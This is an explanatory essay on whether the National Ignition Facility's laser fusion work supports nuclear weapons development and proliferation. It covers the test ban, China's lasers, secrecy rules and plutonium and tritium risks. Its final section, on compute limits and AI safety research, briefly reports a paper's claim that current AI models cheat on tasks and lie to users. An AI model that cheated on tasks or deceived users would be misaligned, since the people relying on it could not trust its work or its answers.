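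Mello also reports that when a campaigner asked Drell for evidence that NIF need not damage America's standing under the NPT, Drell replied that the panel had relied on its own judgement. Other countries' proposals for the test ban were evidence the panel could have considered. According to a Congressional Research Service analyst whom Mello quotes, Indonesia wanted the ban to cover computer simulations; Egypt, Germany and Sweden wanted it to cover preparations for testing; and Iran, Nigeria and Pakistan wanted the test sites closed. None of these proposals became part of the treaty.

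India refused to sign the test ban treaty. On 20 June 1996 its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the Conference on Disarmament that India could not accept limits on its capability while other countries refused an obligation to eliminate their nuclear weapons. Prager and Córdova Carrizales cite this as an example of the instability that stewardship can cause. It is better evidence for their complaint about Article VI, because Ghose wanted nuclear weapons eliminated, and the United States would not have met that demand by cancelling the laser while keeping its warheads.

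India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and then, according to *Dangerous Thermonuclear Quest* (Makhijani and Zerriffi, 1998), announced its own stewardship programme as part of a plan to give up testing eventually. Russia, China, Britain and France have similar programmes. Critics see this as an arms race continued in laboratories. But France's Simulation programme replaced tests in the Pacific, and India evidently hoped to replace testing in the same way, so these programmes are also part of how nuclear states have stopped testing.

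### The fear of a pure fusion bomb

Makhijani and Zerriffi feared pure fusion weapons more than improved versions of existing warheads. In every thermonuclear weapon so far, a fission explosion ignites the fusion fuel, so the builder needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the explosion produces heavy fallout. A pure fusion weapon would ignite its fuel without a fission explosion.

Such a weapon could be very small, because fusion needs no critical mass. An explosion equivalent to one ton of TNT would burn only about 12 milligrams of deuterium and tritium. Makhijani and Zerriffi estimated that its neutrons would kill people over an area roughly a hundred times larger than a conventional bomb with the same blast would. They feared that small nuclear weapons with little fallout would be more tempting to use. The usual controls on the spread of nuclear weapons would also fail, because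 they focus on plutonium and enriched uranium, and tritium was not under international safeguards.

Makhijani and Zerriffi acknowledged that nobody had shown a pure fusion weapon to be feasible. The two main obstacles were igniting fusion fuel without a fission bomb and then making a driver, the energy source that compresses and heats the fuel, small and light enough for a weapon. They warned that NIF could remove the first obstacle, and predicted that the development of pure fusion weapons would then be hard to contain. They wanted work on NIF and Laser Mégajoule to stop, and a limit of 10¹⁴ neutrons per shot on all fusion experiments lasting less than a thousandth of a second. Even NIF's first campaign, which failed, reached about nine times that limit.

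Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division of the Manhattan Project, raised the issue of pure fusion weapons with President Clinton in 1997. He thought attempts to build one would probably fail, but he wanted the United States to renounce them because news of such attempts would damage non-proliferation. Jones and von Hippel, the Princeton physicists, left lasers out of the limits they proposed because a laser is far too large to put in a bomb.

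So far events have supported the view of Bethe and the Princeton physicists. NIF removed the first obstacle in December 2022, but the second is almost as large as it was in 1998. NIF's building-sized laser uses electricity equivalent to about 70 kg of TNT to produce an explosion equivalent to 2 kg at best. Pulsed-power machines are more efficient, but Pacific Fusion needs a campus for the one it is building. There is no public evidence that any country has started to develop a pure fusion weapon since NIF's success, and Prager and Córdova Carrizales argue against stewardship without mentioning such weapons.

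Some danger remains, because NIF's measurements of burning fuel could help someone who had found a compact driver. High explosives are still the most likely way to make such a driver, so a ban on tritium in experiments driven by explosives, which Makhijani and Zerriffi also recommended, would still make sense and would not affect NIF.

### What the laboratories got for accepting the ban

American presidents have twice offered the weapons establishment something in return for a test ban. The Congressional Research Service described both bargains in 2008. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed to support a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space on four conditions, or "safeguards": an aggressive programme of underground tests, laboratories good enough to attract and keep scientists, readiness to resume atmospheric testing, and better monitoring of other countries. President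 Kennedy promised the Senate's leaders that he would honour the conditions, which was instrumental in getting the treaty approved. The United States continued testing underground for another 29 years.

When President Clinton decided in 1995 to seek a complete ban on nuclear tests, stewardship replaced underground testing as the first safeguard. The next four covered modern laboratories, a basic ability to resume testing, monitoring, and intelligence on foreign weapons programmes. Under the sixth, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test if the government could no longer certify a key type of warhead. John Browne, the director of Los Alamos, called this last safeguard absolutely essential.

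The bargain did not persuade enough senators. In the 1999 debate, Henry Kissinger, Brent Scowcroft and John Deutch, all former senior officials, wrote that stewardship was too immature for anyone to judge whether it could replace testing. Six former defence secretaries predicted an "unlearning curve" as designers with experience of testing retired. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright responded by promising the laboratories $45 billion over ten years. Senator Olympia Snowe still thought it would take years or decades to find out whether the new methods were reliable. NIF is unlikely to have reassured the doubters, since the Energy Secretary had learned only that August how much its costs might rise.

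So stewardship helped to make the ban acceptable to a president and his laboratory directors, but it did not win ratification. Nor did it end American tests, because Congress imposed the moratorium in 1992, before the programme existed. But it has plausibly helped the moratorium to last. Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, notes that the secretaries of energy and defence have certified every year since 1996 that there is no scientific, technical or military need to resume testing. Without that assurance, any president who wanted to keep the moratorium would have been in a much weaker position.

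The same record weakens the case for NIF in particular. For the first 26 years of those certifications, nobody had achieved ignition in a laboratory, and for the first 13 the laser was unfinished. Inspections, computer simulations, other experiments and data from old tests were evidently enough for certification. NIF may have helped indirectly, by drawing scientists to the laboratories and by showing their directors that the government meant to keep its promises. Both were reasons for building it, but a different large project might have done the same.

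Nuclear testing has nearly stopped worldwide. Governments set off about 2,000 nuclear explosions between 1945 and 1996, an average of 40 a year. Since then only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested, and North Korea's last test was in 2017. Very small explosions are harder to rule out.

### From "no new weapons" to new warheads

In 1994, when stewardship began, the programme's strategy stated that "No new weapons are being designed." Official policy has since changed a good deal. The following table combines the documents that Prager and Córdova Carrizales quote with the posture review that Veiluva and colleagues cited:

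| Year | Document | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Stewardship strategy | No new weapons in design, but research to seek breakthroughs that could support new ideas later |
| 1994 | Nuclear Posture Review | Keep the ability to design, build and certify new warheads |
| 2002 | Nuclear Posture Review | The threat from the former Soviet Union has fallen |
| 2010 | Nuclear Posture Review | Nuclear terrorism is the most immediate danger |
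| 2018 | Nuclear Posture Review | A rigid policy of "no new nuclear capabilities" no longer suits US needs |
| 2024 | Stewardship plan for fiscal 2025 | Define warheads suited to expected future threats |

The shift toward new warhead designs had no clear starting date. Prager and Córdova Carrizales place it in 2018, when competition between the nuclear powers was growing, but Mello claimed in 1995 that design teams were already working on several new concepts. By 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service, the George W. Bush administration was pursuing a new design called the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which it argued would make nuclear testing less likely. That warhead never entered service, but the W87-1, for which NIF irradiated plutonium in October 2025, is in development.

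Stewardship has therefore gone beyond maintenance. The government never promised to limit it to that, and as early as 1994 its posture review called for the ability to design new warheads. The campaigners of the 1990s read those documents correctly.

It is harder to show that the science caused the change. The 2018 review came more than four years before ignition, and its reasons were political. Stewardship kept designers, codes and experiments available, so a government that wanted new warheads could have them without nuclear tests. With a smaller programme, the same government would have had to choose between keeping the old designs and breaking the moratorium, and critics assume it would have kept the old designs.

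Modernisation could also undermine the moratorium. Prager and Córdova Carrizales point out that designers who make large changes may want a nuclear test to confirm them. Miller, the former Livermore director, expects new designs to stay within well-tested limits. If they do, the risk is small, but neither the test ban nor American law requires this.

### China's machines and the case for expansion

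Creedon and colleagues, writing for the Hudson Institute in 2026, think the danger is that the United States will do too little. They credit NIF, Z and Omega with helping to sustain confidence in the arsenal since 1992, and they want Congress to modernise all three and pay private companies to help build more powerful ones. Their main reason is China, which they say has invested roughly $10 billion in new laser and pulsed-power projects, with three large facilities under construction and two more in advanced planning. One of the five, Julong-2, should reach 50 million amperes, nearly twice the current of Z.

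They warn that these machines could help China to design smaller warheads with higher yields, protect its missiles against nuclear effects and find ways round American missile defences, all without a nuclear explosion. Critics say much the same about NIF. If a large laser can improve Chinese warheads under a test ban, it can improve American ones too, and Creedon and colleagues list nuclear weapons design among the uses of such experiments. They disagree with Prager and Córdova Carrizales much more about what to do than about what the machines are for.

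Prager and Córdova Carrizales see China's new laser in Mianyang as a sign of the race they fear. The evidence that NIF started this race is weak. China was enlarging its whole arsenal, and it had more to gain from laboratory data than the United States did because it had conducted only 45 nuclear tests, compared with more than 1,000 American ones. It might well have built the laser without NIF. NIF did show that a laser of this type could ignite fuel, which must have made the investment look safer.

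Creedon and colleagues cite China's machines as a reason to build bigger American ones, and Chinese officials could cite those to argue for bigger machines of their own. None of the paper's six recommendations is to seek a joint limit.

### Would less science mean more pressure to test?

Prager and Córdova Carrizales compare three policies for the United States. They argue that the present policy, stewardship without testing, feeds an arms race. They think testing with little or no stewardship would probably be worse, because other countries would test too. They favour having neither, apart from a reduced programme to keep the warheads safe and secure, and accept that this would make the warheads' reliability slightly less certain.

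Their preferred policy depends on the United States being able to cut stewardship without drifting back to testing. The 1999 debate suggests this would be difficult. Opponents of the treaty complained that stewardship was too weak and too new, and a deliberate cut would have strengthened their case. Clinton's sixth safeguard adds to the difficulty because it committed the president to consider testing if certification failed. A smaller programme would make such a failure more likely, or at least easier to allege.

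Mello had proposed a way to reduce that risk. The laboratories could keep a small core of experts, inspect the warheads and rebuild them to the original designs whenever their reliability fell too far, all without improved computers or instruments. This might have worked technically, because exact copies would need less new physics than altered warheads do, though someone would still have to judge whether small differences in the copies mattered. A committed government could perhaps have defended such a programme, but the senators who rejected the larger one would probably not have trusted it.

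After the ignition shot of December 2022, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggested that NIF's success would help answer calls to resume nuclear testing. Events since then have seriously tested that idea.

On 29 October 2025, President Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" in a social media post. Two days later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth defended testing as a way to make sure the weapons work (Losey 2025, *Experts*, Defense News). Energy Secretary Chris Wright then said that the planned tests were "not nuclear explosions" and would check the other parts of a weapon. In February 2026, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, indicated that the president had meant real explosions. Yeaw ruled out a return to huge atmospheric tests but said, without giving a date, that the United States would match what China and Russia were doing (Tandon 2026, *US says will match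 alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*).

If the question is whether American warheads work, the government can answer Hegseth by pointing to stewardship, under which it has certified for three decades that it can tell without testing. The experts Losey interviewed thought full tests were unnecessary and would help other countries catch up. Rusten agrees that the United States and Russia would lose most if testing resumed, because they have the most data from past tests, while China would arguably have much more to gain.

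Yeaw's argument is about parity, and NIF has little bearing on it. The administration alleges that China set off a nuclear explosion of about ten tons on 22 June 2020 and muffled it to avoid seismic detection. That is tiny for a nuclear weapon but nearly 5,000 times the energy of NIF's record shot. China calls the accusation "outright lies", and no one outside the US government has confirmed it. The network that monitors the test ban recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, but they were too weak for its experts to identify a cause. According to a speech published by the CTBTO (2026), which runs the network, it can reliably identify explosions of 500 tons or more, just over 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

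The administration has nevertheless based its policy on suspected Chinese tests. In August 2026 Yeaw argued that they justified American preparations for explosive testing (Salem, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*, 2026). In October the US mission to the United Nations called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty" (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization*, 2026). A year earlier, 168 countries had backed an annual UN resolution supporting the test ban, and only the United States had voted against it. Russia has said that it will test if the United States does, and President Putin has asked for options.

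Better monitoring would do more to settle this dispute than better weapons science. Rusten recommends neutron detectors at the old test sites, which could show whether an experiment had produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. France, Britain and the United States proposed talks on such measures in May 2026. US officials told the *Wall Street Journal* in September that they had been quietly discussing the alleged test with China. That month the NNSA set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear blasts (NNSA 2026). The treaty provides for inspections at short notice, but they will not be available until it enters into force.

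The wider prospects for arms control are poor. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but opened no negotiations on their arsenals.

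## Can civilian fusion research be separated from weapons research?

Governments could probably keep fusion power stations apart from weapons work, but nobody has found a reliable way to do the same for research lasers. A government can keep results secret, favour target designs that have less in common with weapons, put civilian and military scientists in different institutions, or rely on outside monitoring. Each of these helps a little, but a weapons scientist can still use any openly published measurement of burning fuel. Monitoring is also limited, since satellites revealed China's large laser building in Mianyang during construction but cannot show what its shots will be for.

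Critics of shared research worry about both vertical proliferation, in which states that already have nuclear weapons improve them, and horizontal proliferation, in which weapons spread to states that have none.

### Secrecy

The Atomic Energy Commission, a forerunner of the Department of Energy, at first kept all laser fusion research secret. It worried that lasers might lead to a new kind of weapon, and laser fusion shared much of its physics and many of its computer codes with hydrogen bombs. The government then declassified the research in stages. The dates below come from the National Research Council and from *Inertial Confinement Fusion R&D and Nuclear Proliferation* (2011), by the Princeton University scientists Goldston and Glaser.

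| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1964 | First classification rules for inertial fusion, which make everything secret |
| August 1974 | Release of essentially all work on direct drive |
| 1979 | Release of the basic idea that trapped X-rays can compress and ignite a separate piece of fusion fuel |
| March 1991 | A review panel recommends releasing most information about small laboratory capsules |
| December 1993 | Release of nearly all information about laboratory experiments |

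The Secretary of Energy had asked for the 1991 review to remove unnecessary restrictions on energy research. The panel, which included members from the national laboratories and the State Department, proposed that, with some exemptions, the government release all information about laboratory capsules that absorb less than 10 MJ and measure less than 1 cm.

NIF's capsules are well within the panel's limits. The one that ignited in December 2022 absorbed about 0.26 MJ and was 2 mm across, a fortieth of the energy limit and a fifth of the size limit. The energy limit applies to what a capsule absorbs and does not restrict what it releases. A capsule that absorbed 10 MJ and performed only as well as the one in 2022 would release about 120 MJ, equivalent to nearly 30 kg of TNT. Limiting absorbed energy has the practical advantage that an experiment does not become secret when it works better than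 expected.

Parts of the computer codes, certain target designs and most details of the Centurion-Halite underground experiments are still secret. Those experiments helped Livermore choose NIF's laser energy. The 1991 panel wanted to release some of the results to give fusion energy more scientific credibility, but energy researchers without a security clearance still cannot examine this evidence.

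Secrecy did not work well even when it covered almost everything. According to Goldston and Glaser, fusion scientists around the world, including some in countries without nuclear weapons, knew about X-ray compression and its connection to weapons before the United States released the idea in 1979. During the 1980s and early 1990s, foreign researchers, who were not bound by American secrecy rules, published detailed results that American scientists still had to keep secret. Goldston and Glaser also note that France published papers on separating plutonium in the 1950s and that centrifuge designs leaked from the Netherlands and Germany in the 1970s and 1980s.

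The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that opposed NIF, had a different objection. In August 1995 the Department of Energy circulated a draft study of NIF and proliferation, which stated that foreign scientists could collaborate on "peaceful research" in about 80 per cent of NIF's experiments. NRDC's *Comments on The National Ignition Facility (NIF) and the Issue of Nonproliferation* replied that the figure showed only how much of the programme the laboratories had persuaded the department to declassify. NRDC asked whether it would all be peaceful if the department released the rest. The objection is sound, because declassifying a result does not change its uses.

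The owner of a commercial fusion plant would also have trouble selling the technology abroad if the targets, or the computer codes needed to design them, were secret. The National Research Council's panel on fusion targets warned that refusing to share technology can itself cause proliferation by pushing some countries into covert programmes or out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The panel expected governments to eventually classify a code by its connection to weapons rather than by the physics it describes. A code that any good university group could write would be open, while a version that weapons designers had adjusted to match nuclear tests would be secret. This seems the most defensible form of secrecy, because few countries have test data and nobody can get it from a textbook. It would leave nearly all laser fusion research open.

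### Direct drive and indirect drive

In a two-stage hydrogen bomb, X-rays from a fission explosion compress a separate component that contains fusion fuel. Indirect drive at NIF works in much the same way, but a laser produces the X-rays inside a hohlraum, and they compress a fuel capsule. Direct drive needs no hohlraum, and the interaction between laser light and the plasma around a capsule has little to do with existing weapons. In 2013 the National Research Council's panel therefore concluded that indirect drive raised more proliferation concerns than direct drive. It thought the difference might eventually stop mattering as the technology spread.

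France has made this distinction a policy. In 2010 Thierry Massard, an official of the French atomic energy commission (CEA), said that CEA would pursue fusion energy only by direct drive, and that European energy programmes would not use weapons codes or check their own codes against them. CEA still uses indirect drive for weapons research at Laser Mégajoule. The United States saw no need for such a rule, and Inertia Enterprises, a Livermore company, is basing its power plant on indirect drive, the method NIF uses.

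Goldston and Glaser doubt that the French rule is enough, because a laser built for direct drive can also fire at a hohlraum. Its operators would have to re-aim the beams, since direct drive works best with light from all sides and a hohlraum lets light in only at the ends, but they could keep the amplifiers and most of the optics. A country with a large direct-drive laser could therefore switch to weapons-like targets much faster than it could build a new machine.

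Direct and indirect drive also differ only in how the fuel is compressed. Once the fuel ignites, it heats itself and gives off neutrons in both designs. When Livermore exposed plutonium from warhead cores to fusion neutrons in October 2025, the hohlraum served only to ignite the target, and a direct-drive target with the same yield would have worked as well. NNSA evidently sees military value in direct drive too, because it sponsors the work at Omega.

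A worldwide switch to direct drive would seriously set back energy research, since only indirect drive has achieved ignition so far. France's rule about codes probably separates the two fields more effectively than its rule about targets, because the code rule keeps knowledge from nuclear tests out of the energy programme. But weapons laboratories are still free to use whatever energy researchers publish.

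### Separate sponsors, sites and staff

Burroughs, the disarmament lawyer who considers ignition at NIF a nuclear explosion, proposes a more thorough separation. If NIF's experiments matter for science and energy, which he calls "a very big if", he wants laser fusion segregated from nuclear weapons work, within countries and internationally. He does not describe how this would work, but presumably a civilian agency would pay for the research and run its own laser with its own staff.

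The United States has separate budgets for weapons research and civilian fusion, but the only laser that has ignited fuel belongs to the weapons programme. Building a second one might cost as much as NIF did. Transferring NIF to a civilian agency would be cheaper, and the new owner could refuse to irradiate plutonium or test warhead parts. But NNSA would almost certainly resist losing a machine that Congress funded mainly for its weapons value.

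Civilian fusion research and weapons research are becoming more closely connected in the United States, as researchers leave the weapons laboratories for fusion start-ups and NNSA makes agreements with private companies. Staff who change jobs take their knowledge with them, so even laboratories with separate owners would still share a lot of knowledge.

China has a civilian laser in Shanghai and a weapons laboratory in Mianyang, about 1,700 km to the west. The Shanghai laser belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national organisation for basic research. After an upgrade in 2023, its 16 beams deliver about 10 kJ, and the academy compares its amplifiers and main components to NIF's. The academy's *SG-II-U High Power Laser Facility* (2025) describes it as a "technology demonstrator for fusion-scale devices in China". Those devices presumably include the much larger laser in Mianyang.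 If so, the two institutions share laser technology even though they have different owners.

The China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP) in Mianyang designs China's nuclear weapons and also leads its work on inertial fusion energy. The most detailed recent account of it in English is *China's Hidden Quest to Win in Pulsed Power Fusion* (Goodrich, 2026), a policy brief for a University of California institute. Goodrich reports that CAEP's pulsed-power machines all serve both weapons and civilian goals, and that Peng Xianjue, one of its most influential scientists, also runs two private fusion companies, one in Beijing and one in Sichuan.

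Putting the research in separate institutions would still help, because a civilian director who decides which shots to fire can keep a weapons programme from using the laser directly. Preventing indirect use is much harder, because the director would also have to stop publishing results.

### What satellites showed at Mianyang

In November 2020 Marshall Billingslea, then the US arms control envoy, released satellite images that he said showed a build-up of Chinese nuclear weapons facilities. One image showed a cleared plot in Mianyang, labelled as one of several "new research or production areas since 2010". Decker Eveleth, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA, told CNN that the site was basically "a patch of dirt" at the time and that construction sped up after China lifted its Covid restrictions (Paddison, *China is building a giant laser to generate the energy of the stars*,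 2025).

In January 2025, Reuters described a facility there with four long arms around a central hall (Feast and Doyle, *Satellite images show China building huge secret fusion research facility, analysts say*). Eveleth interpreted the arms as laser bays and the hall as the place for a target chamber. He had also found construction documents that called the site the "Laser Fusion Major Device Laboratory". Satellite images show only the outside of the buildings, so these documents are important evidence. Together with a layout similar to NIF's, they make a large fusion laser by far the most likely explanation.

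Some experts told CNN that the building might instead house a fusion-fission hybrid. They may be confusing the laser with Julong-2, a pulsed-power machine that CAEP is also planning as a step towards a hybrid reactor. Goodrich treats the two as separate projects. Outsiders know the laser's location but not its design. CAEP presented the design of Julong-2 at an international conference in September 2023, but outsiders are still not sure where it will be built.

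Eveleth estimated that the central experiment hall was about 50 per cent bigger than NIF's. Later accounts applied this figure to the whole facility. CNN reported that the research centre would be about 50 per cent bigger than NIF, and Goodrich writes that the facility should be "at least 50 percent larger". None of these estimates includes the laser's energy. Omar Hurricane, the chief scientist of Livermore's fusion programme, told Reuters that a laser with at least as much energy as NIF could probably fit into a smaller building today. A large hall could equally mean a more powerful laser, more room for instruments or a less compact design.

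Analysts also disagree about what the laser would do for Chinese weapons. William Alberque of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that any country with a NIF-type facility can gain confidence in its existing weapons and design new ones without testing. Goodrich goes further and expects China's new machines to help it build lighter warheads with higher yields. He suggests that some of the results could exceed what the United States could achieve with its present facilities, even if it resumed underground testing. His brief also recommends that the US government form partnerships with private fusion companies, and a serious Chinese threat strengthens the case for them.

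Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, was much less worried, because China has so few past tests to combine with data from a laser. "I don't think it would make an enormous difference," he told Reuters. A short testing record gives China more reason to want laboratory data but also makes the data less useful. Hecker's view fits what is known about weapons codes, which designers trust largely because they reproduce past tests. Still, China has conducted 45 tests, and a laser will add to what it can learn from them.

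Eveleth also mentioned a reassuring interpretation, that a country building such a laser may not be planning to test nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence at best, because the United States has had NIF for years and has threatened since 2025 to resume testing.

Satellite images from November 2025 showed construction still under way. The weapons academy's laser fusion centre advertised for staff that September, and Goodrich reports that CAEP is recruiting 2,000 scientists, engineers and other experts for inertial fusion. Experts guess that the laser will be called Shenguang-IV, after an earlier series of Chinese lasers. In February 2026 a New York Times article, *Deep in China's Mountains, a Nuclear Revival Takes Shape*, described the site as part of a wider expansion of nuclear weapons facilities in Sichuan.

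As of late 2026, there seem to be no public figures for the laser's energy or number of beams, and no reports that it has fired at a target. It is also not known how CAEP will divide the laser's time between weapons and energy. China's foreign ministry referred Reuters' questions about the site to the "competent authority".

Chinese publications provide more evidence of the purpose than the images do. CAEP scientists have written that research in high-energy-density physics will focus in the near and medium term on "serving strategic defense applications" as well as on fusion energy. American officials have described NIF in similar terms. Outsiders need records of a laser's shots to learn how much of its work is for defense and how much is for energy, and satellites cannot supply those records. The public knows that about three quarters of NIF's shots in 2016 fell under stockpile stewardship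 only because Livermore published the figures.

### The dispute over the spread of weapons

The U.S. Department of Energy wrote its 1995 study because a member of Congress had asked whether NIF would help or hinder efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The final version, *The National Ignition Facility (NIF) and the issue of nonproliferation*, concluded that the technical concerns were "manageable" and that NIF supported American nonproliferation goals. Its main technical argument was that fusion data are of little use without data from nuclear tests, so a country that had never tested would probably be unable to develop a thermonuclear weapon that a missile could easily carry.

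NRDC had objected to this reasoning when it appeared in the August draft. It argued that one purpose of stewardship was to let the United States quickly resume developing and testing weapons if it ever left the test ban, and that a laser programme could give a country such as Japan a similar ability. In its view, Japanese scientists could gain experience with thermonuclear physics for decades without anyone declaring a military purpose, and screening foreign visitors to NIF would not prevent this. NRDC therefore rejected the draft's suggestion that fusion research could help only countries that already had simple fission bombs.

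Gsponer and Hurni (2008), in *ITER*, develop the same worry. They wrote while Japan was still competing with France to host ITER, the international magnetic fusion reactor. Japan already had a large stock of separated plutonium and an ambitious laser programme, and they thought ITER would add the missing experience with large amounts of tritium. They call this "latent" proliferation, meaning that a country could make advanced weapons at short notice while keeping to the letter of the NPT. ITER went to France, and Japan still has no nuclear weapons. But their argument does show a weakness in assigning civilian and weapons research to separate institutions, because a country with no weapons laboratory can still build up much of the same knowledge.

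NRDC also disputed the department's claim in the draft that existing nuclear powers would need nuclear tests of a new warhead design before anyone could be confident in it. NRDC replied that France was using its last tests to prepare for a later warhead, which would belong to the same family as a tested one and could be introduced without further testing. NRDC was largely right, since France has relied on its Simulation programme to guarantee its present warheads, although it did test related designs before it stopped testing.

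The draft also stated that no country had ever objected to the 1975 American position that laser fusion was not a nuclear explosive device. NRDC pointed out that in June 1995 India had proposed wording for the test ban that would have prohibited NIF's fusion experiments. NRDC disagreed with the Indian proposal, and the negotiators did not adopt it.

In 2005 NNSA added experiments with plutonium and other weapons materials to its plans for NIF and found no reason to change the conclusions of the 1995 study. Goldston and Glaser disagreed in April 2011, when ignition seemed close. They noted that the study had examined a single laser under American control and considered mainly its unclassified data. Success at NIF could lead many countries to build their own lasers, and those countries would then produce the results that the United States keeps secret.

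Goldston and Glaser also questioned the assumption that a proliferator would not test. India, Pakistan and North Korea had all tested since 1995. They feared that such a country could develop a compact hydrogen bomb with only a few tests by combining fusion data with cheap computers 100,000 times more powerful than those American weapons scientists had in 1970. Each test does a country political harm, so needing fewer would make the attempt more attractive.

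They acknowledged that they could not judge how large this risk was, and asked for an open review by weapons designers, intelligence officials, diplomats and independent scientists. Their scenario is plausible but narrow, because it requires a country that already has fission bombs, can afford a very large laser and is willing to test. North Korea might meet the first and last conditions, but a NIF-class laser would be a huge undertaking for it. China can meet all three, but it has had hydrogen bombs for decades.

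The National Research Council's panel addressed part of the question in 2013. It judged research facilities a greater concern than power plants, because scientists design them to explore many physical problems and equip them to measure what happens inside the target. A power plant would do one thing repeatedly, and its operators would measure only what they needed to run it. The panel also stressed that knowledge of physics is different from knowledge of weapon design. It wrote that, for a country that has never exploded a thermonuclear weapon, no fusion facility can replace what designers learn from nuclear tests. On this point it largely agreed with the 1995 study.

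### Neutrons, tritium and export controls

Fusion power plants raise a different problem because they could produce weapons materials. If operators put ordinary uranium around a fusion chamber, neutrons would turn some of it into plutonium.

NIF produces far too few neutrons to be a practical source of plutonium for weapons. *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (Hua, Desai and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that each fusion neutron could produce about 0.64 atoms of plutonium. NIF's record shot released about 3 × 10¹⁸ neutrons, enough to make less than a milligram. International inspectors count 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb. Producing that much would take about ten million such shots, or some 30,000 years at NIF's recent firing rate.

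A fusion power plant could produce its first 8 kg of plutonium in one or two months, with most of that time spent preparing and restarting the plant. Hua and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Glaser and Goldston that a plant producing 2,500 megawatts of heat could make up to 20 kg of plutonium a week. To reach that rate, the operators would have to bring in about 500 tonnes of uranium and rebuild parts of the plant. They would then have to separate the plutonium chemically.

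Hiding this would be difficult. A fusion plant has no need for uranium near its chamber, so an inspector who found any there would know that something was wrong. In a fission plant, by contrast, uranium is the fuel and plutonium forms during normal operation. A small secret fusion plant would be no easier to hide. The smallest design that Hua and colleagues consider would draw 40 megawatts from the grid and produce 1.8 megawatts of fusion power. Assuming that it runs 85 per cent of the time and uses 80 per cent of its neutrons,

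1.8 × 0.85 × 0.8 × 2.85 kg ≈ 3.5 kg of plutonium a year

where 2.85 kg is the yield from one megawatt of fusion over a year. It would need more than two years to make enough for one bomb, with large power lines, cooling equipment and traces of tritium in the surroundings to give it away.

A fusion-fission hybrid plant would lose fusion's main advantage for preventing proliferation, because it contains uranium by design. CAEP's proposed reactor would surround the fusion target with uranium-238, and Peng presents the fissile material it would breed as a benefit. The National Research Council's panel thought a hybrid would combine the proliferation disadvantages of fission and fusion.

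Tritium is harder to keep track of. A plant producing 1,000 megawatts of heat would have to breed about 60 kg a year. Hua and colleagues quote a Department of Energy figure of less than 20 grams for a typical warhead, which uses tritium in the fusion fuel that boosts its fission explosion. A thousandth of the plant's annual supply, or 60 grams, would therefore be enough for at least three warheads. The 2013 panel expected a diversion of a few grams to be difficult to detect.

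Tritium alone cannot make a bomb, and countries that produce plutonium in reactors can usually produce tritium in them too. The United States already makes it in civilian power reactors in Tennessee. Tritium from fusion plants would therefore add little to an established arsenal. It would matter more to a country that had plutonium and wanted compact warheads, which is why Gsponer and Hurni were concerned about Japan.

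Hua and colleagues conclude that governments should rely on export controls and leave fusion outside the NPT's inspection system. That system covers uranium, thorium, plutonium and equipment specially designed to process, use or produce bomb material. The official equipment lists expressly exclude fusion reactors. Changing the treaty would require a worldwide agreement, which they consider unachievable. Export controls already cover tritium, enriched lithium and some simulation software. Manufacturers could also build in protections, such as remote shut-off or parts that fail unless the supplier replaces them.

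Two of the six authors, including Hua, worked at the fusion company Helion, which would benefit from lighter rules. The paper's evidence about uranium is convincing, but it also supports the National Research Council's view that fusion plants may need international inspections in countries without nuclear weapons. If detectors can find uranium within minutes, as Hua and colleagues write, such inspections would be cheap. Inspectors would still need the right to enter the plant. Hua and colleagues suggest using powers that the International Atomic Energy Agency has had since 1997 to take samples at non-nuclear sites, but those powers apply only in countries that have accepted them.

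Export controls are much less useful against the spread of knowledge. They can stop a company from sending a code or a laser part abroad, but they can't stop a country from experimenting with a laser it built itself. Hua and colleagues reply that the knowledge matters less and less because so much of it is already public. That may be true of the basic physics, but NIF's users are still making new measurements, and Goldston and Glaser worried about results that other countries would produce for themselves.

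International inspection of research lasers would be harder to arrange than inspection of power plants. The 2013 panel thought that mixing military and scientific work would complicate any safeguards. The United States, France and China, which have the largest lasers in operation or under construction, are three of the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises. They accept inspections only of nuclear material at sites they have volunteered.

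## Does AI safety research need frontier-scale compute, and would proposed limits allow it?

Some researchers want governments to limit the training of the most powerful AI models until scientists know how to make them safe. Such a limit could also stop some safety research, much as a strict reading of the test ban would stop laser fusion. Much safety research could continue because it needs only small experiments or existing models, but the limit would block work that requires training a new model on the scale of today's best. One detailed draft agreement would ban training above a fixed amount of computing. An official would decide on exceptions, but either the United States or China could overrule that official.

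### Why a limit raises the question of an exemption

Companies train today's leading AI systems with a program that adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs score well on examples or tasks. Engineers don't write the resulting behaviour by hand, and nobody can determine a model's aims by inspecting those numbers.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley start from the expectation that companies will reach superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, before anyone knows how to keep it from harming humanity. As evidence, they note that current models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers saw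 at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

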